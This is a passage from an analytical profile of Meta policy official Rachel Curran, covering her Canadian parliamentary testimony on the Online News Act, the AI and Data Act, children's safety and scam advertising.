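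The government defends the Act by saying that newsrooms need the money. According to The Logic, a spokeswoman for the heritage minister said the Act had helped struggling outlets and that reliable news mattered more as misinformation spread. Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), an open letter from a union that represents media workers, reports that 142 local outlets closed in five years. The closures show that newsrooms need money, but not that Meta caused the need.

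Curran has also exaggerated how unusual the Act is. In February 2024 she said that no other government had pursued legislation like it. Australia passed a similar law in 2021, and Facebook blocked news there for about a week until the government agreed to amend it.

At the June 2026 hearing, Liberal MP Karim Bardeesy asked her to unblock a single *Globe and Mail* article on how to avoid fraud. She replied that the Act did not let Meta share even one article without accepting the whole payment framework. The Act does not ban sharing, but Meta's legal position depends on carrying no news, so an exception could well weaken it. MediaPolicy.ca reported in November 2026 that, despite the block, minor outlets were posting Canadian Press stories on Meta's platforms daily, and that a legal challenge over this had been before the CRTC for 290 days.

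### News and the trade talks

Since the block began, Curran has repeatedly said that news will return if Ottawa exempts Meta from the Act. She made this offer in December 2023, when she also suggested an exemption for local journalism alone, and again in February 2024 and before the heritage committee on 22 October 2025. By then Mark Carney was prime minister, and Osman (2025) reports in *New federal government seems more open to changing the Online News Act* that Meta thought his government seemed more open to changing the law. Carney had mused that August about replacing or rescinding the Act, but the heritage minister's office told Osman that the government was not considering changes.

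paNOW's *Ottawa remains open to deal with Meta to restore news* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the United States had identified the Act as a trade irritant, and that the office of Marc Miller, by then the responsible minister, said it was talking with Meta. In May, Miller still preferred negotiation to new legislation, according to The Wire Report's *‘I’d rather settle at the table’* (2026).

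Curran told the June hearing that she would love to see Canadian news back, speaking "as a Canadian, not as an official representative of Meta". She may well have been sincere, since she said she used to get all her news from Facebook. But she was appearing as a witness for Meta, which also wants news back, so the remark doesn't show that her views differ from the company's.

Canada broke off the trade talks in August. On 4 November Politico published Curran's prediction that the talks would "very likely" resolve the matter if the two countries reached an agreement after the American midterm elections. She said Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer, a technology blogger, saw no way Meta would allow links if it had to pay for them. He took her to mean that Ottawa would heavily modify or rescind the Act, and thought that telling Politico this "seems like a pressure tactic".

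Two weeks later, Politico reported that Meta and the government had been close to a deal before the talks collapsed, which suggested Curran had some grounds for optimism. The report cited one unnamed official. Meta would have stopped blocking news, pursued commercial deals with publishers and funded two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes Google's money. In return, Meta would have received an exemption, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). Miller would not discuss the reported deal.

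If the report is right, Heer was correct that Meta did not intend to pay for links. It is harder to tell whether Curran was applying pressure. If she knew that a deal had nearly happened, she could have sincerely predicted one while also hoping that her prediction would help.

MediaPolicy.ca objected that Meta would be giving up very little. It expected the commercial deals to be licences to use news in Meta's AI products, which Meta would have sought anyway, from outlets it chose and largely at its own price. Paul Deegan, head of the publishers' association News Media Canada, doubted that the government was retreating. In August he had seen "zero evidence" of it (Legree, 2026, *News Media Canada sees ‘zero evidence’ of shift*), and in November he was confident that the reported deal was only a rumour.

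Geist (2026), in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, saw stronger evidence of a retreat in that month's federal budget, which included roughly $1.5 billion in new or renewed public support for culture and news. He took this as confirmation that Ottawa had largely abandoned making platforms pay. On 2 December Unifor asked Miller to reject any deal without fair compensation, and said that anything below Google's $100 million a year would be a step backwards. The government had still not announced a deal.

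### The artificial intelligence bill

Curran gave her fullest account of Meta's views on AI law on 7 February 2024, alongside witnesses from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, would have required organisations to identify and curb the risks of "high-impact" AI systems (The Logic, 2024). The original text left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Industry minister François-Philippe Champagne had since proposed amendments that listed types of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose AI systems, which people can use for many different tasks.

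She was friendlier to the bill than the other companies' witnesses, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology. She said Meta supported risk-based, technology-neutral rules, that the original bill was "quite good and quite workable", and that "passing something is a good idea". When Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked whether the industry could regulate itself, she said that was not the right approach. She added that her years in government had made her "a fan of smart regulation".

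She raised three objections in her opening statement. Meta did not want the law to treat content moderation and ranking as high-impact. It thought the duties for general-purpose AI were too close to those for truly high-impact systems, and wanted the general-purpose duties to match work by the G7 and OECD and companies' voluntary commitments to the White House. It also opposed the powers to audit companies and access their data.

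Curran told MPs that Meta's real concern was the minister's amendments, which would commit Canada before other countries had settled the same questions. But she also asked for a threshold of "material harm", which the original text lacked, to decide which systems were high-impact. She suggested that Parliament could add a list of uses that worried it, such as health care, employment or election disinformation. This was one of her better suggestions, because the threshold would cover uses nobody had thought of and the list would give companies some certainty.

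After Microsoft's Amanda Craig answered a question about compliance, Curran said that Craig was "being very diplomatic" and that AIDA went well beyond the European Union's AI Act. IT World Canada's *Meta may not bring some products to Canada* compared the moment to a mask dropping. Curran said that Meta could afford to comply but might not launch certain products in Canada, and that the Canadian AI industry would suffer. She also said the EU law lacked the support of countries like France, but ambassadors from all 27 member states, including France, had endorsed it five days earlier.

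She also called the power to access user data remotely "unprecedented in liberal democracies, and even non-liberal countries". This was too strong, because the EU law lets regulators obtain remote access to the data used to train and test high-risk systems. She could reasonably have asked for privacy safeguards on the Canadian power, or for it to cover only training and testing data for such systems.

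Curran also favoured international alignment on tax. She said Meta would be happy to pay a digital services tax if countries agreed on one together: "Just don't make it a one-off." Brian Masse, a New Democrat, replied that the companies had lobbied members of the US Congress, who had been urging Canadian politicians to oppose the tax. Canada dropped the tax in 2025.

Masse's larger question was why Canadians should trust the companies while they waited for a law. He reminded Curran that American regulators had fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for deceiving users about privacy, and asked whether any of the money had gone to affected Canadians. She did not know and promised to find out.

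Others wanted a tougher bill. At an earlier hearing, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association had criticized AIDA for its narrow idea of harm, its lack of transparency requirements and its exclusion of national security institutions, according to the House of Commons transcript. Another witness told MPs that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta offered "no transparency" about how they built large language models or about their risks, according to openparliament.ca. Curran's proposals would not have met these criticisms. A threshold of material harm would have narrowed the law further, and she asked for weaker versions of the audit powers that a regulator could use to check what a company says about its models.

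On openness, she said that Meta shared its research, describing an "open science approach" and work "shared openly with the greater research community". She also mentioned the lab the company had opened in Montreal in 2017. She did not name Llama, the family of models that Meta lets others download, or discuss whether a developer should be responsible for what people do with a downloaded model. No MP asked her about that responsibility, though it mattered for the rules for general-purpose AI that she wanted to soften.

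### Who decides what Canadians see

Curran's most distinctive argument was that "onerous" rules for the systems that choose and remove social media posts would eventually leave government regulators to decide what users see. She told Garon that Meta's systems make that decision now, based on signals about users' interests. When Rick Perkins, a Conservative, asked whether the amendment was a backdoor way to do Bill C-11, the law on online streaming, she said yes, though she wasn't sure it was deliberate.

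She wanted Parliament to debate the limits of acceptable content openly, in a separate bill on online harms. She said that if governments defined misinformation, Meta would enforce the definition, which would be easier than arguing about it internally every day. The offer is surprising because in 2017 she had written in defence of open argument and against suppressing uncomfortable opinions, though she was now speaking for a company.

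Her concern about the amendment had some basis. She said officials had described it as a way to deal with misinformation, and a company told to reduce that risk might quietly hide lawful posts. But a duty to assess and reduce risks is very different from a regulator choosing posts, and it could also cover problems that no definition of misinformation would include, such as a ranking system that keeps showing a teenager material about self-harm. The separate bill that the government introduced less than three weeks later did not fill the gap, because it did not cover misinformation.

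Near the end of the hearing, Garon challenged the whole panel more bluntly. He said the companies claimed to want regulation quickly, yet found fault with this bill and proposed changes to a long list of other laws. He asked whether this was a clever way of saying they wanted no regulation. Amazon's Nicole Foster answered for the panel and denied it. The charge fits Curran less well than Foster, who had called a single law for every use of AI "a bit of a fool's errand". Curran had asked for amendments that the committee could have made. But she had also said that existing laws would be a quicker way to handle deepfakes, election disinformation and copyright, which would have left less for AIDA to cover.

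Both bills died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued. Curran has not set out a comparably detailed position on AI rules since. At the October 2025 heritage hearing on AI and the creative industries, her colleague Kevin Chan made Meta's case for openly released models and for policies that "prioritize innovation". Curran told MPs that new technology had historically come before a boom in creative work, as the printing press came before the novel.

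### Children, misinformation and scams

At the ethics committee in December 2023, Matthew Green read Curran a newspaper report about an unsealed court filing against Meta. The filing alleged that the company had "continually failed" to make effective age checks a priority, which let children under 13 join Instagram by lying about their age. Curran replied that youth safety was a key priority and that Meta had developed more than 30 tools and features for teenagers, according to openparliament.ca. Many of those tools only help if Meta knows the user's age, so citing their number doesn't address the allegation about age checks.

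In October 2025, Curran said Meta's AI systems look for signs that a user is under 18, such as birthday posts and networks of friends. She said they move suspected minors to a more restricted version of the service until they prove their age with an identity document or a facial scan. She also asked the government to use its planned online harms legislation to make app stores verify age. She argued that Apple and Google already collect this information when people set up their phones and could pass it on. This would spare people from sending identity documents to every app, but shift much of the work and the blame to two of Meta's rivals. It is unclear whether she has taken a position on the 2026 online safety bill.

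Her statements about manipulated media have been less careful. In February 2024 Viviane Lapointe, a Liberal, asked why Meta had left up an altered video of President Joe Biden. Curran said that Meta had clear policies against misleading manipulated media and removed it, and that its Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, had found the decision to leave the video up wrong. In fact, the board had upheld the decision but criticized the policy, which covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they hadn't said, and so did not apply to the Biden video. According to openparliament.ca, when the ethics committee studied disinformation in October 2024, Curran left the opening statement to a colleague, Lindsay Hundley.

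By June 2026 MPs were more worried about fraud. David Shipley, who runs a cybersecurity company, told the industry committee about a Reuters report on Meta's internal projections. The projections put annual income from ads for scams and banned goods at about $16 billion, or roughly 10 per cent of revenue. Jon Camfield, who works on fraud policy at Meta and appeared with Curran, said that this was an upper limit and that the true share in 2024 was probably 3 to 4 per cent. Curran, listed in the committee's transcript as director of public policy, said that user reports of scams had fallen by more than half. The drop probably reflects fewer scams, but people may also have stopped bothering to report them, or the scams may have become harder to recognize.

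Ted Falk, a Conservative, then asked whether Meta knowingly let scammers stay after weighing the costs and benefits. "That's bullshit," Curran said. She said Meta had "absolutely zero interest" in revenue from fraudsters and was working to get 90 per cent of its advertising revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year.

Camfield had already given a more complicated answer. He said that if Meta suspects an advertisement is a scam but can't prove it, the company makes it less likely to win the auction for advertising space. Some suspected scams can therefore still run, and Meta earns money when they do. Meta has a reasonable case for this, since banning every suspicious advertisement would also hurt honest small businesses. But the company is then weighing one harm against another, which is close to what Falk had asked about.
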